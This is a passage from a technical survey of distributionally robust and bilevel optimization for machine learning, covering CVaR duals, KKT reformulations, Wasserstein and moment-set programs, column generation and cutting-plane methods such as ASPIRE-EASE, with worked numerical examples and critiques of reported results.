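Limits on the alteration create another difficulty. If the loss rises steadily with a pixel's value, the attack pushes the pixel to its upper limit, and if the slope changes sign, the pixel jumps to the lower limit. There is no derivative at the jump. Sow and colleagues replace the hard limits with a log barrier, a penalty that grows without bound as a pixel approaches its limit. Suppose the limit is 0.03 and the loss rises at a rate $g$. Ignoring the opposite limit, a barrier of strength $c$ gives

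$$\delta=0.03-\frac cg$$

With $g=1$ and $c=0.001$, the pixel stops 0.001 short of the limit, where the curvature is 1,000. Weakening the barrier to $c=0.0001$ brings the pixel closer to the limit but raises the curvature to 10,000. Pixels away from their limits have much lower curvature, so the linear system becomes badly conditioned unless the algorithm rescales it.

Sow and colleagues reduce the usual small-batch bias with a running average and prove convergence for the combined method. On CIFAR-10 they report a 3.5 per cent improvement in robustness to a standard gradient-based attack, mostly on vulnerable examples. That figure is for the whole method and doesn't isolate the implicit term's contribution.

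### Survival models and estimated multipliers

A survival model predicts the time until an event, such as a patient's death. The standard Cox loss compares each patient who dies with everyone still under observation at that time. Changing one patient's weight therefore affects the loss terms of others, so the closed-form reweighting solutions do not apply.

Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models Under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, use two sets of weights. The nominal weights $q'$ can drop a fraction $\epsilon$ of the data as suspected outliers, and the worst-case weights $q$ concentrate on a fraction $\alpha$ of what remains:

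$$\min_\theta\ \min_{q'}\ \max_{q\,:\,q_i\le q'_i/\alpha}\ \mathcal L(q,\theta)$$

With an ordinary loss that is a sum over examples, this is the CVaR version of DORO.

The nominal weights affect the worst case only through the caps $q'_i/\alpha$, so the algorithm doesn't need the derivative of $q$. The KKT multiplier $\mu_i$ of a cap measures how much the worst-case loss would rise if the cap were higher, and $\mu_i/\alpha$ serves as the gradient for $q'_i$. For a weight at its cap,

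$$\mu_i=\max\{0,\ g_i-\nu\}$$

where $g_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to $q_i$ and $\nu$ is the common derivative for weights strictly between zero and their caps. All other multipliers are zero. With ordinary losses of 1, 2 and 4 and $\alpha=1/2$, the worst-case weights are 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The second weight lies between its limits, so $\nu=2$, and the third has $\mu_3=2$ and a gradient of 4. Moving 0.01 of nominal weight from the first example to the third raises the worst-case loss by 0.04, so the outer step moves weight the other way.

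In their experiments, Kim and colleagues take one gradient step on $q$, estimate the multipliers from the result, update $q'$, and then update the model. For a linear model, each round takes time of order $n(d+\log n)$ for $n$ patients and $d$ features and requires no Hessian.

They tested the method on METABRIC, a breast cancer data set, and FLC, which records blood measurements and survival in a general population. To create outliers, they changed the survival times of the training patients with the highest predicted risk, using the top 2 per cent for linear models and the top 5 per cent for neural networks. The scores below are for the worst of four patient groups and use the C-index, the share of comparable patient pairs that a model ranks correctly. Random ranking scores 0.5.

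| Data and model | Ordinary Cox | Outlier-robust Cox | Chi-squared DRO | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METABRIC, linear | 0.501 | 0.562 | 0.574 | 0.613 |
| METABRIC, network | 0.508 | 0.545 | 0.533 | 0.585 |
| FLC, linear | 0.618 | 0.611 | 0.626 | 0.631 |
| FLC, network | 0.623 | 0.602 | 0.624 | 0.630 |

The gains on METABRIC are fairly clear. On FLC, the gains are much smaller than the standard deviation between runs (about 0.03 to 0.04), and the new method predicted survival probabilities less accurately than ordinary Cox models did. With only 2 per cent outliers, the network version did worse than the outlier-robust Cox model on both data sets, by about 0.015 on METABRIC and 0.013 on FLC.

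For linear models on FLC, 100 iterations of the updates took 0.8 seconds, compared with 18.1 seconds for chi-squared DRO and 0.4 seconds for ordinary Cox fitting.

### Where the gradient fails

All these formulas assume that the inner problem has only one solution near the current point. If two assets have the same worst-case return, any split between them may be optimal, in which case $H$ is singular and the decision has no derivative. A small quadratic penalty makes the solution unique, but it also changes the decision. Ma, Ning and Du assume uniqueness, as do Ohnemus and colleagues.

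The Cox loss can break this assumption even with two patients. Suppose both die and the model gives them equal risk. If the patient who dies later has weight $q_2$, the weighted loss is $q_2\log q_2$, which is highest at $q_2=0$ and $q_2=1$. Gradient ascent from $q_2=0.3$ ends at 0, while ascent from $q_2=0.5$ ends at 1. The convergence theorem of Kim and colleagues excludes such cases by assuming a unique global maximiser.

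Constraints that switch on or off cause kinks, such as the one at $\lambda=2/3$ in the chi-squared example. The worst-case expected loss changes at a rate of −1.75 just above this value and −0.75 just below it. Ohnemus and colleagues criticise the layers of Ma, Ning and Du for overlooking such kinks. The convergence proof by Ohnemus and colleagues uses conservative Jacobians, which are generalised derivatives that still obey the chain rule at almost every point along any smooth path. The proof establishes convergence to a critical point, which need not be a minimum.

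A small change in the losses usually leaves CVaR weights unchanged. Their derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at ties, so it doesn't indicate when the weights are close to a jump.

Stopping the inner problem early can change the outer solution. Suppose the inner objective is $\frac12(y-x)^2$ and the outer one is $\frac12(y-1)^2$, so the correct solution is $x=1$. Ten inner gradient steps of size 0.1 from $y=0$ reach only $y=0.651x$. Unrolling gives the derivative of this unfinished solution, 0.651, while the implicit formula gives the derivative of the exact one, 1. Both lead to $x=1.54$, where the unfinished $y$ equals 1. Starting each inner search from the previous $y$ fixes this example, because the inner error then shrinks over successive outer steps.

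The survival algorithm also carries its weights over from one round to the next, but its theory assumes an exact inner maximum before every outer step. One update per round can leave the weights far from that maximum. If training starts with equal weights, every multiplier is zero until some weight reaches its cap, so the algorithm can't start removing outliers before then. At $\alpha=0.1$ the cap is ten times the nominal weight. With the published step size of 0.01 and 200 rounds, a patient's weight reaches the cap only if the loss derivative for that patient stays roughly 1.15 or more above the average throughout training.

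## Replacing the inner problem by its dual or optimality conditions

Constraint-based conversions avoid differentiating the inner solution, so kinks and ties cause less trouble. The two standard conversions use duality and the KKT conditions. CVaR is a good example for comparing them because its inner problem is a linear program.

### The dual version of CVaR

The dual of this linear program is the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula with threshold $\eta$, except that a slack $s_i$ replaces each term $\max\{0,\ell_i-\eta\}$. The slack must be at least zero and at least $\ell_i-\eta$. Both levels are now minimisations, so they merge into one:

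$$\min_{\theta,\eta,s}\ \eta+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^n s_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_i\ge\ell(\theta,z_i)-\eta,\quad s_i\ge0$$

The conversion adds $n+1$ variables and $2n$ inequalities. In the running example, with losses 1, 2 and 4 and $\alpha=1/2$, the best threshold is 2 and the slacks are 0, 0 and 2. The value is $2+\frac23\times2=3.333$, as before.

If the loss is convex in $\theta$, the merged problem is convex too. For linear regression with absolute errors, it is a linear program in which each loss constraint splits into two, one for each sign of the error. With 10,000 examples and 50 coefficients, the program has 10,051 variables and 30,000 inequalities, a routine size for a modern solver.

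For a neural network, the loss constraints are non-convex and too complicated for a general-purpose solver, so gradient descent on the original formula is the practical choice.

### The KKT version

The KKT version keeps the weights as variables. Write $r_i=\eta+s_i-\ell_i$ for the surplus in each loss constraint. The weights must still sum to one and lie between 0 and the cap of $1/(\alpha n)$, $s_i$ and $r_i$ must be non-negative, and two complementarity conditions must hold for every example:

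$$p_i\,r_i=0,\qquad s_i\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha n}-p_i\Big)=0$$

An example with positive weight therefore has no surplus, and an example with positive slack has its weight at the cap. The outer problem minimises $\sum_i p_i\ell_i(\theta)$ over $\theta$, $p$, $\eta$ and $s$ under these conditions. In the running example, the weights are 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the surpluses are 1, 0 and 0, and every product is zero.

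Without the complementarity conditions, the outer problem would minimise over the weights too, which would give the most favourable weights. In the example, these are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the expected loss is 1.333 instead of 3.333.

The complementarity conditions make the problem non-convex. They allow $p_1=0$ with $r_1=1$ and $p_1=0.5$ with $r_1=0$, but not their midpoint, where the product $p_1 r_1$ is 0.125. Each example's weight can be at zero, at the cap or in between, so a solver may have to search up to $3^n$ combinations. The objective also contains products of weights and losses, which are non-convex even if the losses are linear in $\theta$.

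Complementarity conditions also violate a common constraint qualification, one of the regularity conditions on which standard nonlinear solvers rely. This qualification, due to Mangasarian and Fromovitz, requires a direction that moves strictly inside every inequality that holds with equality, while still satisfying the equations to first order. At the solution above, $p_1=0$ and $r_1=1$. Moving inside $p_1\ge0$ means increasing $p_1$, which makes the product $p_1r_1$ positive, violating complementarity. Hence no direction meets the requirement, and the same is true at every feasible point of a problem with complementarity conditions.

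As a result, the solver's own multipliers may not exist or may be unbounded. Here the constraints $p_1\ge0$ and $p_1r_1=0$ have the same gradient, so adjusting one multiplier can cancel an increase in the other. Both can then grow indefinitely, and Newton-based methods may slow down or stall.

### Binary variables and relaxation

One remedy turns each complementarity condition into a choice between two cases. For the condition $p_ir_i=0$, introduce a variable $u_i$ that must be 0 or 1 and require

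$$p_i\le\frac{u_i}{\alpha n},\qquad r_i\le M(1-u_i)$$

where $M$ is a large constant. If $u_i=0$ the weight is zero, and if $u_i=1$ the surplus is zero. The other condition needs its own binary variable, so there are $2n$ in all.

If $M$ is too small, it can exclude the correct solution. The running example needs $M\ge2$ because the third slack is 2. With $M=1$, no weights and multipliers satisfy the conditions at these parameters. The solver then rejects the parameters and may report worse ones as optimal. For CVaR, the range of the losses is a safe choice, provided it covers every $\theta$ the solver might consider. In other inner problems, the multipliers may have no known bound.

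An excessively large $M$ slows the search. Solvers temporarily let the binary variables take fractional values to get a lower bound on the objective. In the running example with the losses held fixed, this bound is 2.259 for $M=3$ but only 1.335 for $M=1{,}000$, almost as low as without complementarity. The solver then has to try many more combinations. A large $M$ also magnifies rounding errors. If a solver accepts 0.00001 as zero and $M$ is a million, a variable that should be zero can be as large as 10.

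Relaxation avoids binary variables by requiring each product to be at most a small number $\varepsilon$, then solving the problem repeatedly as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. A positive $\varepsilon$ leaves some room inside the constraints, so ordinary nonlinear solvers work better. The solvers may still stop at a local solution, and the numerical difficulties return as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero.

The relaxed problem also reports too small a loss. The amount follows from an identity for any feasible weights and multipliers:

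$$\Big(\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_i s_i\Big)-\sum_i p_i\ell_i=\sum_i p_ir_i+\sum_i s_i\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha n}-p_i\Big)$$

The expression in brackets on the left is at least the worst-case loss, and each of the $2n$ products on the right is at most $\varepsilon$, so the reported loss can be too low by at most $2n\varepsilon$. In the example, $\varepsilon=0.01$ gives 3.313 instead of 3.333. With $n=50{,}000$ examples, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 requires $\varepsilon=10^{-7}$.

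### When duality is enough

The dual version needs no complementarity conditions because unnecessary slack raises the objective and the minimisation removes it. This works whenever the outer problem minimises the worst-case loss, with or without a regulariser, as in standard robust training. It also works for a constraint that caps the worst-case loss, since the constraint holds whenever some feasible dual point has a value below the cap.

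Even an analyst who wants the worst-case weights rarely needs the KKT version, because for convex losses the multipliers the solver returns for the $n$ loss constraints are those weights (0, 1/3 and 2/3 in the example). If several weightings tie, these multipliers also balance the gradients of the losses at the optimum, so they are the fixed weights in Słowik and Bottou's result.

The KKT version is useful when the weights appear elsewhere in the model. A company might minimise the worst-case error of a system and also limit its average response time under the same worst-case mix of requests. The dual version has no variable for this mix. The other main use of the KKT version is for problems where the follower has its own goals, so its best response may be neither the best nor the worst for the leader.

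### Finite programs for Wasserstein balls and moment sets

When the distribution can move to new data points, the conversion takes two steps. Dualising over the probabilities leaves a constraint that must hold at every possible data point, and a second dualisation turns it into a finite list of constraints. Reweighting existing data points needs only the first step, because the list of points is already finite.

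The second step requires a loss with a suitable shape. Suppose it is the maximum of $K$ functions that are linear in the data:

$$\ell(\theta,z)=\max_{k\le K}\big\{a_k(\theta)^\top z+b_k(\theta)\big\}$$

Absolute error and the hinge loss of support vector machines have two pieces each. Suppose also that the possible data satisfy $Cz\le d$. For a Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$ whose transport cost is a norm, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn showed in 2018 that robust training is equivalent to

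$$\min_{\theta,\lambda,s,\gamma}\ \lambda\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_i$$

subject to, for every example $i$ and piece $k$,

$$a_k^\top z_i+b_k+\gamma_{ik}^\top(d-Cz_i)\le s_i,\qquad \|C^\top\gamma_{ik}-a_k\|_*\le\lambda,\qquad \gamma_{ik}\ge0$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm, the most a linear function can rise per unit of distance. The program is the Wasserstein dual derived earlier, with the inner maximisation for each example replaced by the multipliers $\gamma_{ik}$ on the constraints that bound the data. It is convex if $a_k$ and $b_k$ are affine in $\theta$, and it is a linear program if the norm is also the 1-norm or the $\infty$-norm. More generally, the pieces of the loss may be concave in the data instead of linear.

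With 1,000 examples, two pieces and upper and lower limits on ten features, the program has 40,000 entries of $\gamma$, 1,000 slacks and one $\lambda$, besides the model parameters. It has 2,000 loss constraints and 2,000 norm constraints. Without limits on the data, $\gamma$ disappears and the program reduces to the average loss plus a norm penalty.

Limits on the inputs can lower the worst-case loss. Suppose the losses of 1, 2 and 4 each rise by 1 per unit of a single feature, and the radius is 0.1. The norm penalty gives 2.433. If each input can rise by at most 0.05, the true worst case is 2.383, which the program attains at $\lambda=0$ with every $\gamma$ equal to 1.

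Many losses don't fit this form. Logistic loss is curved and convex in the data, so it would need infinitely many linear pieces, although the norm formula still applies when inputs are unbounded. A loss that adds shortage penalties over 24 locations has $2^{24}$ pieces, or nearly 17 million, unless the transport cost allows each location to be treated separately. This reformulation generally can't be used for neural networks.

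The program for moment sets doesn't depend on the number of training examples at all. Suppose the averages of certain linear functions of the data have upper limits, $\mathbb{E}[Az]\le m$, and the data again satisfy $Cz\le d$. With the same kind of loss, robust training becomes

$$\min_{\theta,t,u,q}\ t+u^\top m$$

subject to, for every piece $k$,

$$b_k+q_k^\top d\le t,\qquad C^\top q_k=a_k-A^\top u,\qquad u,q_k\ge0$$

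A problem with ten features, two pieces, and limits on every feature and every mean has 61 extra variables, whether the limits come from a hundred observations or a million. Tian and Zeng (2026) state the version for a linear loss in *A Primal Perspective on Distributionally Robust Optimization* and credit Wiesemann, Kuhn and Sim with the broader result. Their version is exact if some data point and some distribution satisfy the relevant limits strictly. Second-order cone or semidefinite limits on the data lead to convex programs of the same type.

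For example, let $z$ lie between 0 and 4 with a mean of at most 1, and let the loss be $\max\{0,z-2\}$. The dual problem is to find the straight line that lies on or above the loss for every allowed $z$ and is as low as possible at $z=1$. This line is $z/2$, so the worst-case expected loss is 0.5. The worst distribution puts three quarters of its mass at 0 and one quarter at 4, the two points where the line touches the loss.

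### Followers with their own goals

For a convex follower problem that satisfies a constraint qualification, the KKT conditions describe the best response exactly, but the combined problem can still be hard to solve. *Near-optimal robust bilevel optimization* (Besançon, Anjos and Brotcorne, 2019) notes that when the leader's choice affects which responses are feasible, bilevel problems are NP-hard even if every function is linear.

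Requiring an exactly optimal response can also make the leader's plan fragile. In an example from Besançon and colleagues, the leader wants the smallest $x\ge0$ such that the follower's choice $v$ is at least $1-x/10$. The follower maximises $v$, which can't exceed $1+x/10$. The KKT solution is $x=0$ and $v=1$. But if the follower accepts any value within 0.1 of its best, $v$ can fall to 0.9 and violate the leader's constraint. To protect against this, the leader needs $x=0.5$. The follower's best value is then 1.05, and its lowest acceptable value, 0.95, just meets the constraint.

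Standard robust training doesn't have this problem. If the distribution that occurs is slightly less harmful than the worst case, the loss can only be lower.

*Strategic Decision-Making Under Uncertainty through Bi-Level Game Theory and Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses both conversions in one model. A central planner sets stock levels and shipments under uncertain demand, and facility managers respond by minimising their own costs. The model replaces the managers' problems with their KKT conditions, which become constraints, and replaces the planner's worst-case problem over a Wasserstein ball with its dual. The algorithm alternates between updating the decisions, using a piecewise-linear approximation of the worst case, and updating a multiplier in small, damped steps.

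The simulations used a supply network with 24 nodes and 76 links, scaled from a standard road-traffic benchmark. These are the reported cost reductions:

| Method | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.10 | Radius 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stochastic programming | 1.8% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Shen and colleagues | 15% | 18% | 22% |

The paper's abstract describes the 22 per cent as a saving over stochastic methods, but the zeros suggest the baseline is the deterministic model. If so, the saving over stochastic programming is 20 per cent. At the largest radius, the method met 96 per cent of demand, compared with 86 per cent for ordinary robust optimisation. The method's worst-case cost was about 12 per cent below that of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's method, which has no leader and follower.

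The theory behind these results has serious gaps. Shen and colleagues call the final program convex, but it still contains the managers' complementarity conditions, which are non-convex. They prove that convergent subsequences approach points satisfying the KKT conditions and conclude that these points are optimal, which doesn't follow in a non-convex problem. They also assume a loss that is convex in the uncertain data, but their formula is designed for concave losses and would return infinity for a squared demand error. The claimed guarantee of optimality therefore doesn't hold, though the simulations may still show a real benefit from modelling the managers' response.

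### Building the worst case from a growing list of points

Tian and Zeng keep the worst-case distribution explicit instead of dualising the whole problem. Their framework, BiCS, minimises a cost subject to limits on worst-case expected values, which also covers robust training if the cost is an upper limit on the worst-case loss. It starts with a short list of possible data points and repeats these steps:

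1. A master problem finds the best decision, assuming that the distribution can only put weight on the listed points.
2. A subproblem holds that decision fixed and searches the full ambiguity set for a worst-case distribution.
3. If this distribution breaks a limit by more than the tolerance, the algorithm adds all its points to the list. Otherwise it stops.

The master problem's inner problem is a small linear program over the weights. Tian and Zeng replace it with either its dual or its KKT conditions, and use large constants in the KKT version only when valid bounds are available.

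The master problem recomputes the weights over the whole list in each round instead of keeping the earlier ones. One of the paper's examples shows why this helps. The data can be 0, 1 or 2, with a mean of at most 1.5, and the decision $x$ must satisfy $x\,\mathbb{E}[z^2]\le1$. Suppose earlier rounds found one distribution on 0 and 1 and another on 1 and 2. Keeping both distributions fixed allows $x$ up to 0.5. Adjusting the weights within each pair lowers this limit to 0.4, and combining all three points gives the true limit of 1/3, because the worst distribution uses 0 and 2.

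The subproblem is the difficult part. If a worst-case distribution exists under $T$ moment limits, then there is one with at most $T+1$ points. One version chooses all these points and their weights at once, which gives a non-convex program. The other, column generation, alternates between two easier tasks, finding the best weights for the current points by linear programming and using the multipliers to find the most useful new point.

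In the earlier case, with $z$ between 0 and 4, a mean of at most 1 and a loss of $\max\{0,z-2\}$, suppose the current points are 0 and 3. The weights that maximise the expected loss are 2/3 and 1/3, which give 0.333, and the multipliers define the line $z/3$. The loss exceeds this line most at $z=4$, by 0.667, so 4 is added to the points. The weights then become 3/4 on 0 and 1/4 on 4, and the line becomes $z/2$. The loss is nowhere above this line, so the search ends with the correct value of 0.5.

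Tian and Zeng tested the framework on knapsack problems, which select the most valuable items within uncertain resource limits. Within an hour, the dual reformulation solved 48.1 per cent of 160 instances and the version with the non-convex subproblem solved 64.4 per cent. Column generation solved all of them. These are average times in seconds for some of the cases, using column generation with early stopping:

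| Ambiguity set | Items | Decisions | Dual reformulation | BiCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on the mean | 600 | continuous | 16.8 | 24.1 |
| Limits on the mean | 600 | yes or no | over 3,600 | 72.0 |
| Wasserstein, 300 samples | 150 | continuous | 101.1 | 242.5 |
| Wasserstein, 300 samples | 150 | yes or no | over 3,600 | 54.8 |
| Limits on mean and second moment | 100 | yes or no | not available | 0.5 |

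The overall success rates combine continuous and yes-or-no decisions, on which the dual reformulation performed very differently. With continuous decisions, it was faster in seven of the eight cases that used mean limits or a Wasserstein distance based on absolute differences. It failed mostly on yes-or-no decisions, for which it becomes a large integer program with weak bounds. It also timed out on three of the four continuous cases that used Euclidean distance. That is surprisingly slow for convex problems with 80 items and at most 100 samples, so the way the program was written may be partly responsible.

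BiCS has a larger advantage when no compact dual is available. This was the case with the second-moment limits, which made the search over data points non-convex, and with many constraints that had to hold with a minimum probability. In 180 tests of such constraints, the dual reformulation solved 21 per cent, while every version of BiCS solved them all.

The explicit worst-case distribution can also show that an ambiguity set is implausible. In one example, limiting only the mean gave a worst case concentrated on a few points. When the set also required minimum shares of the data to lie near the mean, the worst case was more spread out and the minimised cost fell from −66.12 to −68.29. The same requirement barely changed the cost when the set already had second-moment limits.

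None of the timed tests trained a machine learning model, but their results support using the ordinary dual for robust training when the parameters are continuous and the losses are convex and piecewise linear.

### Upper and lower bounds on the worst case

An inexact dual solution overestimates the worst-case value, while an unfinished search for the worst case underestimates it. In the running example, the true CVaR is 3.333. A poor threshold of 1, with slacks of 0, 1 and 3, gives a bound of 3.667, and a search that stops at the weights 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 gives 3.1.

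Only the upper bound supports a robustness guarantee. Rahimian and Mehrotra describe a common guarantee, in which a number calculated from the training data is, with a chosen probability such as 95 per cent, at least as high as the expected loss on new data. The exact worst-case loss can serve as this number if the ambiguity set contains the true distribution with that probability. A higher number is still valid, though it may lead an analyst to reject an acceptable model. A lower number may not be valid. For example, if the safety limit is 3.2, an analyst relying on a reported loss of 3.1 would approve a model whose worst-case loss is 3.333.

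For CVaR, any threshold $\eta$ gives a valid upper bound if each slack is set to $\max\{0,\ell_i-\eta\}$. Setting the slacks this way also repairs small constraint violations left by a solver. The loss doesn't have to be convex in $\theta$, so the bound holds for a neural network even if training stopped at a poor solution. Subtracting the expected loss under any allowed weights from the upper bound gives a limit on the bound's error. In the example, the upper bound is 3.667 and the expected loss is 3.1, so the bound is at most 0.567 too high.

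The Wasserstein program has the same advantage for piecewise-linear losses, because feasible multipliers $\gamma$ prove that no allowed data point has a higher penalised loss. The dual formula for neural networks lacks this advantage because it still contains the search over inputs that can undermine the certificate of Sinha and colleagues.

Column generation gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss from the current weights, and an upper bound by adding to it the largest height of the loss above the current line. With the points 0 and 3 in the example above, the bounds are 0.333 and 1, and the worst-case loss is 0.5. But the upper bound requires an exact search for the largest height. Gradient ascent from $z=1$ would move to $z=0$, a local maximum where the height is zero. The algorithm would then stop and report 0.333 as both bounds, although the worst-case loss is 50 per cent higher.

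## Cutting planes and value-function penalties

The dual and KKT conversions write out the whole inner problem in advance. A cutting-plane method starts with a few of its constraints and adds others only when the current model violates them. A value-function penalty needs only the inner problem's optimal value.

### One constraint for each distribution

The epigraph form of robust training introduces a variable $h$ for the worst-case loss:

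$$\min_{\theta,h}\ h\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i=1}^n p_i\,\ell(\theta,z_i)\le h\ \text{ for every } p\in\mathcal P$$

For fixed parameters, the smallest $h$ that satisfies all the constraints is the worst-case expected loss, so the solutions are the same as before. Since there are usually infinitely many constraints, the cutting-plane loop works with a short list of distributions:

1. Minimise $h$ over $\theta$, using only the constraints for the distributions on the list. This is the master problem.
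2. Find the worst distribution in the full ambiguity set for the resulting $\theta$.
3. If its expected loss exceeds $h$ by more than a chosen tolerance, add its constraint and repeat. Otherwise stop.

To apply the loop to the running example, we make the losses depend on a parameter $\theta$, using $1-\theta+\theta^2/4$, $2+\theta^2/4$ and $4+\theta+\theta^2/4$. At $\theta=0$ they equal 1, 2 and 4 and have the gradients −1, 0 and 1 used earlier. The ambiguity set is the CVaR set with $\alpha=1/2$, so no weight can exceed 2/3. The list starts with equal weights.

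| Master problem | $\theta$ | $h$ | Worst-case loss at this $\theta$ | Weights to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 2.333 | 3.333 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| Second | −1.333 | 2.889 | 3.000 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 |
| Third | −1 | 2.917 | 2.917 | none |

The first round adds the constraint $\frac{10}{3}+\frac23\theta+\frac14\theta^2\le h$, which lowers $\theta$ to −1.333. At this value, the first loss now exceeds the second, so the worst-case distribution changes and the second round adds another constraint. The solution of the third master problem satisfies every constraint in the full set.

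The loop also gives lower and upper bounds on the best achievable robust loss. The master problem's $h$ is a lower bound because that problem leaves out constraints, and the worst-case loss at any $\theta$ is an upper bound. The gap between them falls from 1 to 0.111 and then to zero.

At the solution, the two added constraints each have a multiplier of 1/2. Averaging their distributions gives weights of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, at which the weighted loss gradients sum to zero. The constraint for equal weights has a multiplier of zero, and deleting it would not change the solution.

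A CVaR set has finitely many corners (six here), and some corner is always a worst case, so the loop must end. With thousands of examples, there are too many corners for this to give a useful limit on the number of iterations. A chi-squared or KL ball has a curved boundary with infinitely many candidates, so the loop may approach the solution without reaching it and relies on the tolerance to stop.

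### Why the cuts stay valid for neural networks

Each added constraint is one of the original constraints, so it can't exclude any pair of $\theta$ and $h$ that the robust problem allows. It is linear in the weights for any model. It contains the loss function itself rather than an approximation around the current parameters, so the loss doesn't have to be convex in $\theta$. Finding the worst distribution is no harder when the model is a neural network, because that step uses only the list of losses.

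The master problem becomes harder because it now requires training a network to minimise the largest of several weighted losses, and gradient descent may stop at a poor solution. If it does, $h$ is no longer a reliable lower bound on the best robust loss, but the worst-case loss of the trained network is still an upper bound.

Training a network to convergence after every new cut would also take a lot of computation. Practical versions add cuts while training continues.

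### ASPIRE-EASE: cuts for training across many devices

*Distributed Distributionally Robust Optimization with Non-Convex Objectives* (Jiao, Yang and Song, 2022) applies this approach to data stored on $N$ separate devices, called workers. Its method, ASPIRE-EASE, treats each worker as a group and protects against the worst weighting of the workers. A central server, the master, coordinates the training without collecting the data.

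Their ambiguity set, the CD-norm set, surrounds a prior weighting $q$:

$$|p_j-q_j|\le b_j,\qquad \sum_{j=1}^N\frac{|p_j-q_j|}{b_j}\le\Gamma,\qquad \sum_{j=1}^N p_j=1$$

The bound $b_j$ limits how far one worker's weight can move, and $\Gamma$ limits the total movement. Suppose three workers have average losses of 1, 2 and 4, equal prior weights and bounds of 1/6. At $\Gamma=0$ the worst-case loss is the average, 2.333. At $\Gamma=1$ the worst-case weights are 0.25, 0.333 and 0.417, with a loss of 2.583. At $\Gamma=2$ they are 0.167, 0.333 and 0.5, with a loss of 2.833. Raising $\Gamma$ further has no effect because the third worker's weight has reached its bound.

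When the bounds are equal, sorting the workers by loss is enough to find the worst weights in time proportional to $N\log N$. For the general case, the paper proposes sorting the products $b_jf_j$, where $b_j$ is the worker's bound and $f_j$ is its loss. This order can be misleading because it ignores that the weights must sum to one. A worker with a loss of 2 and a bound of 0.3 would rank above one with a loss of 4 and a bound of 0.1, although weight should move towards the second. A one-dimensional search for a shared multiplier, as for chi-squared weights, would solve the problem.

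Every worker keeps its own copy of the model, and a constraint requires all the copies to match the master's. The algorithm gives each cut and each matching constraint a multiplier, then repeats these steps:

1. The active workers take a gradient step on their copies and send the master their parameters and losses.
2. The master updates the shared model, $h$ and the multipliers of the cuts.
3. The active workers update the multipliers of their matching constraints.

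The master proceeds once $S$ workers have reported, provided every worker reports at least once in a fixed number of iterations. In the experiments $S$ was 1.

Every few iterations during an initial phase, the master also searches for the worst weights and adds a cut if the current cuts don't account for them. It removes any cut whose multiplier was zero at both the current and the previous iteration, like the equal-weights constraint in the example above. Removing cuts also matters for the theory, because the bound on the number of iterations grows with the maximum number of cuts.

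That bound is of order $\epsilon^{-6}$ for non-convex losses, so halving the tolerance multiplies it by 64. The proof assumes that the master's variables keep moving by at least a fixed amount until the algorithm reaches a stationary point, which is an assumption about the algorithm's behaviour as well as the problem. The result also applies to a list of cuts that is frozen after the initial phase, so it does not rule out the model later drifting to a point where a distribution missing from the list is the worst. One more search for the worst weights at the end of training would detect this.

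The experiments used three collections of movement-sensor recordings (SHL, Person Activity and SC-MA) with neural networks, and Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, with logistic regression. FedAvg is the standard method for training across devices, AFL allows any mixture of the workers, and DRFA-Prox adds a penalty for moving away from a prior. These are the test accuracies on the worst worker:

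| Method | SHL | Person Activity | SC-MA | Fashion MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 70.0% | 56.3% | 49.5% | 66.6% |
| AFL | 78.1% | 58.4% | 54.6% | 77.3% |
| DRFA-Prox | 78.3% | 58.6% | 54.6% | 78.0% |
| ASPIRE-EASE | 79.2% | 59.4% | 56.3% | 78.8% |

Most of the improvement over FedAvg comes from adaptive weights, which all three robust methods have. ASPIRE-EASE improves on DRFA-Prox by 0.8 to 1.7 percentage points. This gain is smaller than the reported variation between runs on SHL, but clearer on SC-MA.

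The differences were much larger when some malicious workers tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the model give a chosen wrong answer. On SC-MA the attack succeeded 76 per cent of the time against AFL, 55 per cent against FedAvg, 31 per cent against DRFA-Prox and 15 per cent against ASPIRE-EASE. AFL did worst because it can give a malicious worker a very high weight, which is the same problem as with mislabelled examples, but at the level of groups. Jiao, Yang and Song credit ASPIRE-EASE's result to its prior, which keeps the weights of malicious workers low, so the protection depends on the quality of that prior.

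In the ablation, removing inactive cuts sped up convergence, but most of the speed came from asynchronous updating. The comparison didn't include an asynchronous method that computes the worst weights directly, without cuts. Since sorting gives those weights when the bounds are equal, it is unclear how much the cuts themselves help.

Cuts are more useful for ambiguity sets with harder inner problems, because only the search for the worst distribution has to change. An extended version, *Federated Distributionally Robust Optimization with Non-Convex Objectives* (Jiao, Yang and Song, 2023), adds five other sets, including an ellipsoid and a Wasserstein set, and analyses how much computation each requires. For the ellipsoid, each new cut requires solving a second-order cone program. The extension also adjusts the number of active workers during training to speed up convergence.

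### Cuts in the space of the model's variables

In *Asynchronous Distributed Bilevel Optimization*, Jiao and colleagues apply cutting planes to general bilevel problems, where the cuts are of a different kind. Their method, ADBO, requires the inner variable to stay close to an estimated inner solution $\varphi(x)$:

$$\|y-\varphi(x)\|^2\le\varepsilon$$

When the current point violates this constraint, the algorithm replaces the left-hand side with its tangent plane at that point and adds the resulting linear constraint on $x$ and $y$. If the left-hand side is convex, it never falls below its tangent plane, so the cut removes only points that violate the constraint.

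Without convexity, a cut can remove correct solutions. Suppose the inner solution is $y=x^2$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$. At $x=0$ and $y=1$, the constraint's left-hand side is 1 and its slope is 0 in $x$ and 2 in $y$, so the cut is $1+2(y-1)\le0.01$, or $y\le0.505$. The cut excludes the point $x=1$, $y=1$, which satisfies the original constraint exactly.

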